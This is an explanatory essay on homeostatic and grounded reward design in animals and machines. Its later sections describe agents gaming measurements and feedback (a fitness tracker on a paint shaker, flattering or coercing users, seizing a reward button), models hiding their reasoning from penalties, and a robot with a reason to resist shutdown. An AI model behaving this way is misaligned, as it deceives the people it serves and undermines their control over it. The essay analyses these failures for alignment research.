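It also makes animals cautious. A rat whose only deficit is 6 units of water gets a reward of 20 from a guaranteed drink of 2 units. A gamble with equal chances of 4 units or nothing delivers the same amount on average, but its average reward is 16, because drinking 4 units gives a reward of 32.

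### Why growing thirsty doesn't pay

Homeostatic reward penalises an animal for moving away from its set point as well as rewarding it for returning, so the animal gains nothing by repeatedly making itself thirsty and then drinking. A rat that goes from its set point to 6 units short loses 36 units of reward, and drinking 6 units returns 36. The simulated cyclist had no such penalty for moving away from its goal, so it could gain reward by riding in circles.

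Without discounting, the reward of −36 for growing thirsty and the reward of 36 for drinking cancel, so the rat has no reason to seek or avoid thirst. With γ = 0.9 and the drink one step later, the total is −36 + 0.9 × 36 = −3.6, so staying at the set point is better.

The same holds for any route back to the set point. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on. The discounted rewards add up to

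(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so when γ is below 1, it gets the most reward by minimizing the discounted sum of its future drives. (Potential-based shaping has a similar sum, but its discounting makes the intermediate terms cancel completely.) *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves the equivalent result for an animal whose state changes continuously instead of in steps.

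Keramati and Gutkin conclude that this may be why animals discount future rewards. The proof shows that an animal with this particular reward needs to discount, but a different reward would remove that need. An animal that received a penalty equal to D at every step would avoid thirst without discounting, because every moment of thirst would be penalized.

A forward-looking learner will also prepare for trouble, which Hull's theory couldn't explain. Researchers gave rats a distinctive signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the rats got the signal but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance.

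Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response. Suppose the alcohol would leave a rat 2 degrees too cold, with a drive of 4. If the rat first warms up by 1 degree, it is 1 degree too warm before the injection and 1 degree too cold after it, with a drive of 1 each time. An animal may even let one deviation grow for a while to correct another. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of fever, which raises body temperature but helps the body fight an infection.

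An animal can't learn by trial and error that a body temperature of 45°C is fatal. In another simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, 100,000 agents started 30 units from their set point and moved one unit at a time, with no initial information about which direction was good. Over 1,500 steps, none got further than 61 units away, because each step in the wrong direction brought an immediate penalty. Such penalties protect an animal only from dangers that build up gradually. A poisonous mushroom, for example, may do its damage before the animal feels any change.

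### Water, food and salt

An experiment that David McFarland published in 1969 suggests that reward depends on more than the reduction of a bodily need. Thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water. One group received it by mouth, and the other received the same amount through a tube into the stomach. The first group soon switched to the yellow key and pecked less as their thirst faded. The second group never adopted the yellow key, although its water would have relieved their thirst just as well.

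In another test, McFarland gave birds water partly by mouth and partly by tube, in varying proportions. They stopped pecking after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. Water in the stomach therefore ended their thirst but didn't teach them which key to peck.

To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates what a drink will do for the body from its taste and feel in the mouth. Reward depends on this estimate, so it can come at once, which fits the speed of the dopamine response. Thirst ends only when the water takes effect in the body. Their simulated birds behaved like the real ones, but this is weak support because the researchers set the estimate for water in the stomach to 0 in advance. The mouth also cannot be the only source of reward. In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues found that mice that could not taste sweetness still learned to prefer sugar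 water to plain water, presumably because their bodies detected the sugar after they swallowed it.

Recordings from mice show that the brain also anticipates relief. Zachary Knight and colleagues gave particular neurons a protein that glows when they are active and measured the light through an optical fibre. In hungry mice, neurons that promote eating became less active within seconds of the mice detecting food, before the first bite. In thirsty mice, neurons that promote drinking became less active within about a minute of the first sip, well before the water had restored the blood's balance.

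These neurons seem to track the need the mouse can expect to have shortly, so their activity is part forecast and part measurement. In separate experiments in 2015, mice learned to avoid flavours and places they had experienced while researchers artificially activated their hunger neurons. This fits the idea that a high drive is unpleasant and lowering it is rewarding.

In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The rats disliked the water and learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deprive the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, although no salt water came and they had not tasted any since becoming deprived.

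If the rat had stored only a single negative value for the lever, it would have avoided the lever until new experience changed that value. Multiplying the value by the strength of the need, as in some theories, would only have made it more negative. The result makes sense if the rat had learned that the lever predicts salt and then worked out what salt was worth in its new state. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their model that does this by predicting an action's outcome, estimating the effect on the body, and calculating the reward from the current drive.

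*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine responses to salt, which depend on both the taste and the animal's need for salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory to how the brain adjusts learned values when the body's needs change.

### Sweeteners, electrodes and curiosity

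Hungry animals readily drink water sweetened with saccharin, which provides no energy. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the sweet taste leads the brain to overestimate how much the drink will reduce hunger. On this account, sweetness is a proxy for energy that works well where sweet things contain sugar but fails with artificial sweeteners.

Another explanation is that animals simply like some tastes. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, such as taking an extra bite of dessert when full. Keramati and Gutkin allow for this by adding a bonus T to the reward when food is tasty. If D is the square of the distance from the set point and each bite adds K units of energy, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With K = 1 and T = 4, the animal behaves as if its set point were 2 units higher, so it keeps eating after it has had enough.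 If each bite contains half as much energy and tastes just as good, the shift doubles to 4. The formula describes overeating well, but T is an extra number that the drive doesn't explain.

Electrical stimulation of the brain can reward an animal without reducing hunger, thirst or any other known need. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to give themselves a small current. When the electrode was in certain places, the rats pressed again and again. Schultz and colleagues note that rats often choose such stimulation over food and sex.

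This was a serious problem for Hull's claim that animals learn only by reducing drives, but less of a problem for the narrower claim that brains normally compute some rewards from bodily needs. The current may activate the neurons that carry the result of that computation. The rat would then learn as usual, but from a signal that no longer depends on the state of its body.

Curiosity is harder for Hull's theory to explain. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe hungry rats that explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, rats that crossed electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys that pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Two observations count against the reply Hull's followers could make, that these animals had learned to enjoy exploring because it used to lead to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before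 they could have learned this, and exploring doesn't lose its appeal when nothing follows it, as a learned reward would. Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity evolved as a reward in its own right.

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that correspond to a quantity the body regulates. They leave novelty and social rewards to future work, and note that parents sometimes sacrifice their own survival for their young.

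Juechems and Summerfield try to extend the theory to human ambitions by treating goals as set points. A student who wants to become a lawyer would then find each step towards law school rewarding because it reduces the distance to her goal. In an experiment they cite, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in one part of the frontal cortex tracked how much each choice evened out the numbers, regardless of the total. But the payment rule rewarded balance, so the experiment can't show that people seek balance among their own goals. The extension also replaces the question of where rewards come from with the question of where set points come from. Those for hunger and thirst are plausibly inborn, but Juechems and Summerfield admit they don't know how people come to want to climb a mountain.

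### Rewards that evolution might choose

Evolution favours animals that leave more descendants, but a reward that measured this reproductive success, or *fitness*, would come too late to teach an animal what to eat. Singh and colleagues therefore define the best reward function as the one that gives a particular kind of learner the highest average fitness over the environments it might be born into, whether or not the reward itself resembles fitness.

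They tested the idea on a larger version of the food-and-water task that Booth and colleagues later gave their experts. The world had 36 squares divided into four rooms, and the corners that held food and water varied from one lifetime to the next. The agent gained one unit of fitness for each step it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, as in the later version.

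Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. For each one, they trained agents from scratch over lifetimes of up to 75,000 steps and measured how much fitness they collected. The best reward looked like this:

| State | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
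| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Many rewards, including this one, produced higher fitness than the best reward based on hunger alone. All of them penalised thirst in a hungry agent. An agent rewarded only for being fed has to discover that drinking will later allow it to eat. With the best reward overall, drinking while hungry immediately raises the reward from −0.05 to −0.01, so the agent learns to drink much sooner.

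The size of the penalty mattered. The best difference was 0.04, and agents whose rewards made relief from thirst too attractive drank enough but ate less.

The benefit comes from the learner's limits, since an agent that could work out the best behaviour immediately would do at least as well with fitness itself as its reward. The researchers also left out much of what makes evolution difficult, because they defined fitness themselves and tested every candidate reward in turn. Still, the simulation shows how an animal could come to enjoy something that adds nothing directly to its fitness, without having to learn to enjoy it during its lifetime.

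### Feelings, Elliot and the card decks

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that when people consider an option, they partly re-experience the bodily feelings that followed similar choices in the past, such as a tight stomach or a racing heart. He argued that these feelings, which he called *somatic markers*, steer people away from bad options and towards good ones, often before they have reasoned about them. In reinforcement learning terms, a somatic marker is closer to a learned value than to a reward, because it forecasts how an option will turn out.

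Damasio's best-known case is a patient he calls Elliot. Surgeons had removed a brain tumour from Elliot along with damaged tissue in his frontal lobes. He still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and language, but he could no longer manage his life. He would spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some papers. He lost his job, put his savings into a bad business venture and divorced twice. He described all this with little sign of distress. In the laboratory he could list many ways to handle a social problem and predict their consequences, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

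Damasio concluded that Elliot couldn't choose well because his options no longer felt good or bad. This is plausible, but one patient isn't enough to establish it, because the damage might have separately impaired his emotions and his ability to decide.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task, published in 1994, to measure the problem. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, choosing each from one of four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some.

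| Deck | Win per card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while patients with damage like Elliot's kept returning to A and B. In a 1997 follow-up, the researchers measured tiny changes in sweating. Healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from a bad deck, and did so before they could say which decks were bad. Their bodies seemed to react to the bad decks before they consciously knew which ones were bad. The patients never developed this sweating response.

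Critics have questioned nearly every part of this interpretation. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well could nearly always explain why. The original questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew, so players may have known which choices were good before they began sweating.

People may sweat more before choosing from the bad decks because those decks have larger wins and losses, rather than because they expect to lose overall. When Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the task in 2002 so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses, players still preferred the good decks but sweated more before choosing from them.

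The patients may have done poorly for another reason. Decks A and B look better at first, because their wins are larger and the heavy losses come later, so a player has to abandon an early preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses appeared from the start, and patients with this kind of damage then did as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have struggled with the original task because they had trouble changing their minds, rather than because they lacked bodily warnings. Healthy players don't always behave as the theory predicts either. In later studies many favoured deck B, probably because only one in ten of its cards carries a loss.

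Choosing well in the task doesn't require a body. Schultz and colleagues report that a simple program using temporal-difference learning closely matched human choices in similar card games. People may still use bodily signals, but good choices alone are no evidence that they do.

A more direct test is to study people whose brains receive little information about such bodily changes. Patients with a disease that prevents normal changes in heart rate and sweating have performed normally on the task. This is compatible with Damasio's theory, because he also proposed an "as-if" route in which the brain imitates a bodily feeling without involving the body. But this makes the theory much harder to test, since neither the presence nor the absence of a bodily response would clearly count against it.

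## Would bodily or real-world signals solve the problem for machines?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, suggested in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that machines may lack something like emotions. He described a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. Like Damasio's patient Elliot, the man still did well on tests, but he made very bad financial decisions and could take hours to choose his socks. Sutskever concluded that emotions may shape people's value function in a way that evolution has hard-coded, and that people may need this to act effectively.

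Sutskever also gave an example of how a value function could help train a language model. Suppose a model spends a thousand steps on one approach to a maths problem before it becomes clear that the approach leads nowhere. With a value function, training could then discourage that approach without waiting for a grade on a finished solution. He expects developers to use value functions more, but says they could achieve the same things without them, "just more slowly". He is more concerned that models generalise much worse than people do.

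A method that only speeds up learning can't fix a bad reward. Emotions might do more, because Sutskever describes them as inborn, whereas a reinforcement learning agent normally learns its values. An inborn emotion could be a first estimate that experience later overwrites. Wiewiora's proof about initial value estimates suggests that this would speed up learning without changing the goal. Alternatively, the emotion could persist regardless of experience. If a roofer still dreads heights after 20 years without a fall, the dread is closer to a reward than to a forecast that experience corrects. Anyone who wanted to give a machine such an emotion would have to decide what the machine should dread.

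Sutskever thinks emotions serve people well because they are simple. Complex mechanisms can be very useful, but simple ones are useful in more situations, and emotions that evolved mostly in earlier mammals still work in a very different world. He concedes that hunger, if it counts as an emotion, guides people badly where food is abundant. Hunger is an awkward exception because it is one of the oldest and simplest signals, yet it stopped matching what the body needs when people changed their surroundings.

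The brain-damage case is weak evidence, for the same reasons that Elliot's case is. Some neuroscientists also doubt that brains compute values for most choices.

### Robots that can be damaged

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio had made a related proposal in 2019, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They wanted engineers to build robots from soft materials with many sensors, so that the robots could detect damage and would have to keep themselves in working order. They argued that such a robot would have goals of its own, because some events would be good or bad for it regardless of what its designers had specified.

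The proposal depends on vulnerability. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines this as a loop in which an agent in poor condition is also less able to look after itself. For example, a robot with a weak battery might move more slowly and so take longer to reach its charger.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a more general design. *Interoception* is the sensing of the body's internal state. A machine's internal variables might include its battery charge, its temperature, the strain on its motors and its uncertainty about its own predictions. Each has a preferred range, and the reward at each step is

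r = task reward − λ × cost of leaving the preferred ranges

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the machine's condition counts. That condition can also change how the machine explores. When it is poor, the machine might stick to actions it knows or search more widely for a remedy.

Candia-Rivera suggests that this design may keep task success from making up for severe internal damage. Subtraction alone doesn't guarantee that. If λ is 1, a task worth 10 is still worth doing when the damage penalty is 6, just as a crash was worth risking under many of the published driving rewards. The designers would have to make the penalty rise steeply enough to outweigh any task reward. The framework is still only a proposal, and its formula starts with a task reward that the internal variables don't supply.

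### Agents that share food

Yoshida and Man simulated agents with homeostatic rewards to find out when they help each other. They based the simplest simulation on capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh with a neighbour that has none. One agent, the possessor, has food. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which can't do anything for itself. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of falling to low energy at each step, and it stays there until it eats. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

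The possessor's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low, and its reward is proportional to the fall in drive. The researchers compared four versions of the possessor. One had only its own drive, and another could also observe its partner's energy. A third could not observe the partner, but its drive included half of the partner's:

D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

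The fourth had both the observation and the shared drive.

Suppose the possessor is well fed and the partner is hungry. Passing food lowers the partner's drive by about 2.9. A possessor with only its own drive gains nothing from this and may go hungry in the meantime, while one with the shared drive gains about 1.5. If both are hungry, the possessor with the shared drive gains 2.9 from eating and 1.5 from passing, so it still feeds itself first.

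Among the agents that controlled the food, only those with the shared drive learned to keep both agents fed. If they couldn't observe their partner, they passed food very often, whether or not it was needed. Those that could observe it were more likely to pass food when its energy was low. Observing the partner made no difference without the shared drive. The same pattern held when the agents could move around. In one of these worlds, an accident could leave either agent unable to move, and agents with the shared drive learned to bring the other food and get it moving again.

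In another test, the possessor had to infer its partner's energy from an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from the energy level. The possessor had access to its own energy level, so it learned to decode its own expressions and then decoded its partner's the same way. The table shows the average number of steps the runs lasted when the possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares.

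| Possessor | Learned to read expressions | Did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Shares the partner's estimated drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

Each agent uses 0.003 units of energy per step, and the run ends if either agent's energy falls 1 unit below its set point. A partner that starts at its set point and never eats therefore lasts about 333 steps, so the possessors in the first row gave little or no help. Sharing the drive partly worked even when the possessor had not learned to read expressions, which the researchers did not expect, but those results varied widely between runs.

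The researchers partly built in the main finding by writing the partner's need into the reward and choosing its weight. The finding still shows that information about another agent's need isn't enough to produce help. But whether helping requires a shared drive depends on the form of the reward. A homeostatic reward depends on changes in drive, so a possessor that stays well fed receives about 0 per step and loses nothing when its partner's collapse ends the run. If it had received 1 for every step, it would probably have learned to feed its partner out of self-interest.

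Reading expressions also worked because the same network produced them in both agents. A robot and a person have no such network in common.

### Rewards from measurements

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton look for rewards in the outside world instead of the agent's body. They object that people giving feedback usually judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences, so an agent can't discover good strategies that its judges underrate. They want *grounded rewards*, which measure those consequences. A report from someone who has eaten a cake is grounded, unlike an expert's opinion of the recipe. Their other examples include exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels.

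One fixed measurement would not let users give an agent different goals, so Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level system. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and computes a reward from the measurements that suit the user's goal. The user sometimes reports how satisfied she is, and this feedback adjusts the network. Unlike a reward model, which learns to score behaviour as people would, this network uses people's judgements mainly to select measurements, so a small amount of feedback could guide a lot of learning.

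In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to improve her fitness, and the reward depends on her heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose the network first calculates the reward by adding the fall in her resting heart rate (in beats per minute), her extra hours of sleep per night and her extra thousands of steps per day. The assistant recommends long walks late at night. She reports that she is exhausted, so the network multiplies the sleep term by 4 and the steps term by 0.5.

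| Plan | Fall in heart rate | Extra sleep | Extra steps (thousands) | First reward | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks late at night | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Cycling and earlier nights | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Tracker attached to a paint shaker | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The feedback corrects a real mistake, since cycling now beats the late walks. But the paint shaker earns the most both times.

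If an assistant is teaching a user Spanish, its reward could be her exam results. If she takes only one exam a year, the assistant has very little to learn from. Her mark is a grounded reward for the teaching, because it measures what the teaching led to, but part of it may be an examiner's opinion of an essay.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents work alone for long periods. They also see a safety benefit in rewards that can change. An agent with a fixed reward for making paperclips might use up the Earth's resources, but their agent's reward could change when people showed concern. They compare this to the way people revise each other's goals when someone games the system, and accept that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

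In another interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton says that language models trained to imitate people have no definition of the right thing to say, whereas in reinforcement learning the right thing to do is whatever brings reward. This gives the agent a clear standard but no independent way to notice when that standard is wrong.

### Gaming the measurements and the feedback

The paint shaker example comes from Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how rewards work in the brain, agrees that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience but expects this plan to fail. An agent could also drug the user so that she sleeps longer, force her to exercise, or bribe or threaten the examiner to raise her Spanish mark.

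User feedback is another signal that the agent can influence. Silver said in a podcast that an agent that understood people's distress would change course when its paperclips began to upset them, though he didn't claim to have all the answers. Byrnes replies that the agent could instead force people to show less distress. He compares the network's possible rewards to a snake pit, because a better way to choose among them doesn't help if every combination of measurements leads to dangerous behaviour. In the fitness example, the network could stop counting steps, but the assistant might then recommend a drug that slows the heart without making anyone fitter.

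Designers usually fix such failures by trial and error. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

Byrnes's examples require very different levels of ability. An agent needs little ability to flatter a user for good feedback, and ChatGPT did something similar after OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up ratings. To force her to exercise, an agent would need great power over people. Byrnes challenges people to write down any reward for such a powerful agent and let him explain how the agent would game it. His challenge asks people who propose such rewards to defend them, but it doesn't prove that every reward is dangerous.

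In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that agents will follow rewards too literally because designers write them in code rather than ordinary language. Rubric rewards weaken this argument, since their criteria are in ordinary language. But a language model has to apply the criteria, and an agent can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

In the discussion of Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton, one commenter pointed out that AlphaZero learned in games that offered almost no opportunity for reward hacking. The commenter suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking before they could build equally capable agents for other tasks. Byrnes answered that a person with a reward button could avoid much of the problem by pressing it only after the agent had actually succeeded, for example by earning a billion dollars. The person wouldn't need to know how to do the task, just as people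 can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. He expects the button to work until an agent can seize it.

Even before then, he doesn't expect it to work for research on AI alignment, because wrong arguments can convince the person holding the button. Many essays have the same problem, since a reader who finds one persuasive may never learn that its argument was wrong.

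Another commenter suggested that an agent might learn early on, while still too weak to coerce anyone, that coercion brings bad feedback. Byrnes compared this to chess. A program soon learns that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program still finds positions where sacrificing the queen wins.

### Social instincts as rewards

Byrnes thinks a better reward function probably exists, because most people care about others even when they could get away with harming them. He attributes this to social instincts that are part of an innate human reward function. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that the rewards from these instincts depend partly on what a person is thinking. For example, someone who believes a distant friend is suffering feels bad immediately, even if nobody is watching. A reward that depends only on visible behaviour punishes only the lies that someone detects, so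 an agent may learn merely to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes uses a spider as an example of how this might work. The brain can have an inborn detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that is out of sight in the room. If only visible spiders were unpleasant, people could learn to avoid the unpleasant feeling by closing their eyes. He proposes that the brain learns a predictor from cases where the spider is visible, and that this predictor can trigger the unpleasant signal when a person only thinks about a spider nearby. For sympathy, he suggests that a similar predictor learns only when another person is present. If it kept learning at other times, it would gradually stop responding to people who are absent.

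Byrnes says nobody yet knows how this part of the human reward function works. To copy it, designers would have to base some of the reward on an agent's thoughts. The agent might then learn to hide them, as some language models did when researchers penalised their written reasoning.

Human instincts are also an imperfect model for machine rewards. Byrnes thinks people get a small reward whenever they imagine their friends would approve of them, which can make them behave well. In his example, the same reward also makes someone enjoy mocking a stranger's jeans.

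### Reward as evidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward signal both changes the agent's estimates and defines what the agent should maximise. De Font-Reaulx (2026) separates these roles in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposing that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, *basic value*, which the mind tries to maximise. He compares this to sight, where the signal from the retina is evidence of an object's distance, but not the distance itself.

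He developed the theory to explain human motivation. If people's rewards were only inborn signals from things like food and pain, love and science would matter only as ways to produce those signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggered them. If rewards came from achieving acquired goals, something else would have to explain how people acquired them.

Treating the signal as evidence avoids both problems. If someone wants a doughnut but wants it less after reading that it has 600 calories, they have lowered their estimate of its value without taking a bite. *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* discusses a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't want to do it. On de Font-Reaulx's account, the sadist could regard the enjoyment as misleading evidence.

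For a machine, this would remove the benefit of faking the signal. Suppose the fitness assistant thinks a plan has a 50% chance of being good for the user. Good plans improve the tracker's readings 90% of the time, and bad plans do so 30% of the time. If the readings improve, the chance that the plan is good rises to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If the assistant has attached the tracker to a paint shaker, the readings will improve whether the plan is good or bad, so they provide no evidence about the plan and the estimate stays at 50%.

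But the assistant can reason this way only if it knows how the readings relate to the user's fitness, and someone has to build in or teach that relationship. De Font-Reaulx notes that learning fails when the signal is systematically misleading. If an agent's basic value is healthy eating but the signal it learns from is sugar, more experience won't correct its estimates.

His theory also doesn't require basic value to correspond to anything in the world. He imagines a man, Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness and whose behaviour makes sense even if nothing is holy. This is reasonable in a theory of how minds work, but designers need the agent's basic value to match their intended objective, and the theory doesn't explain how to do that. Inverse reward design, which also treats a reward as evidence, has a similar limitation because the true reward must be among the candidates the robot considers.

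A commenter on *Reward Function Design* drew the same distinction. When Byrnes asked for algorithms of each kind, the commenter named temporal-difference learning for the ordinary kind but knew of no well-known algorithm that clearly fitted the other, though some existing methods use similar ideas.

### From a body to an essay

A body can supply a reward for staying alive, but a good essay doesn't directly change anyone's temperature or blood sugar. Suppose a robot has to sell essays to pay for its electricity. Its battery level provides a reward, so nobody needs to write one for each essay, and the robot might learn to write well. But this homeostatic reward depends on sales, which are only a proxy for quality. If buyers prefer the tidy list of reasons for closing Main Street to the careful essay about the bakery, the robot will learn to write lists.

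Silver and Sutton cite "Reward is enough". If that paper is right, the robot might become an excellent writer this way, but it would still write whatever sold.

An agent that shares other people's drives comes closer to having a reward for fairness. Suppose it has 4 units of food to divide between two people, one 6 units short and the other 2 units short, and each person's drive is the square of the shortage. If the agent gives everything to the hungrier person, both end up 2 units short and the total drive is 2² + 2² = 8. If it divides the food equally, the total is 4² + 0² = 16. The agent therefore gives all the food to the hungrier person, which many people would call fair. But they might disagree if the other person had paid for the food, and hunger doesn't measure who paid. Courts and hiring panels must weigh many such considerations.

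People have bodies and can write good essays and make fair decisions, so bodily rewards don't prevent this. If Byrnes is right, much of the connection between bodily rewards and such work comes from caring about other people and wanting their approval. The work of a machine with similar instincts would still depend on whose approval it sought and what those people approved of. A writer who wants to impress careless readers, for example, has little reason to check the facts.

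Bodily rewards are better suited to tasks where the machine's condition is part of what the designers want. A warehouse robot, for example, should recharge before its battery runs out and rest a motor that is overheating. But if the robot earned a reward for every hour in good condition, it would lose all its future reward if switched off, so it would have a reason to resist. A reward for changes in drive largely avoids this, because a robot already at its set point has nothing to gain by staying on. A robot with a low battery could still gain by staying on long enough to recharge.
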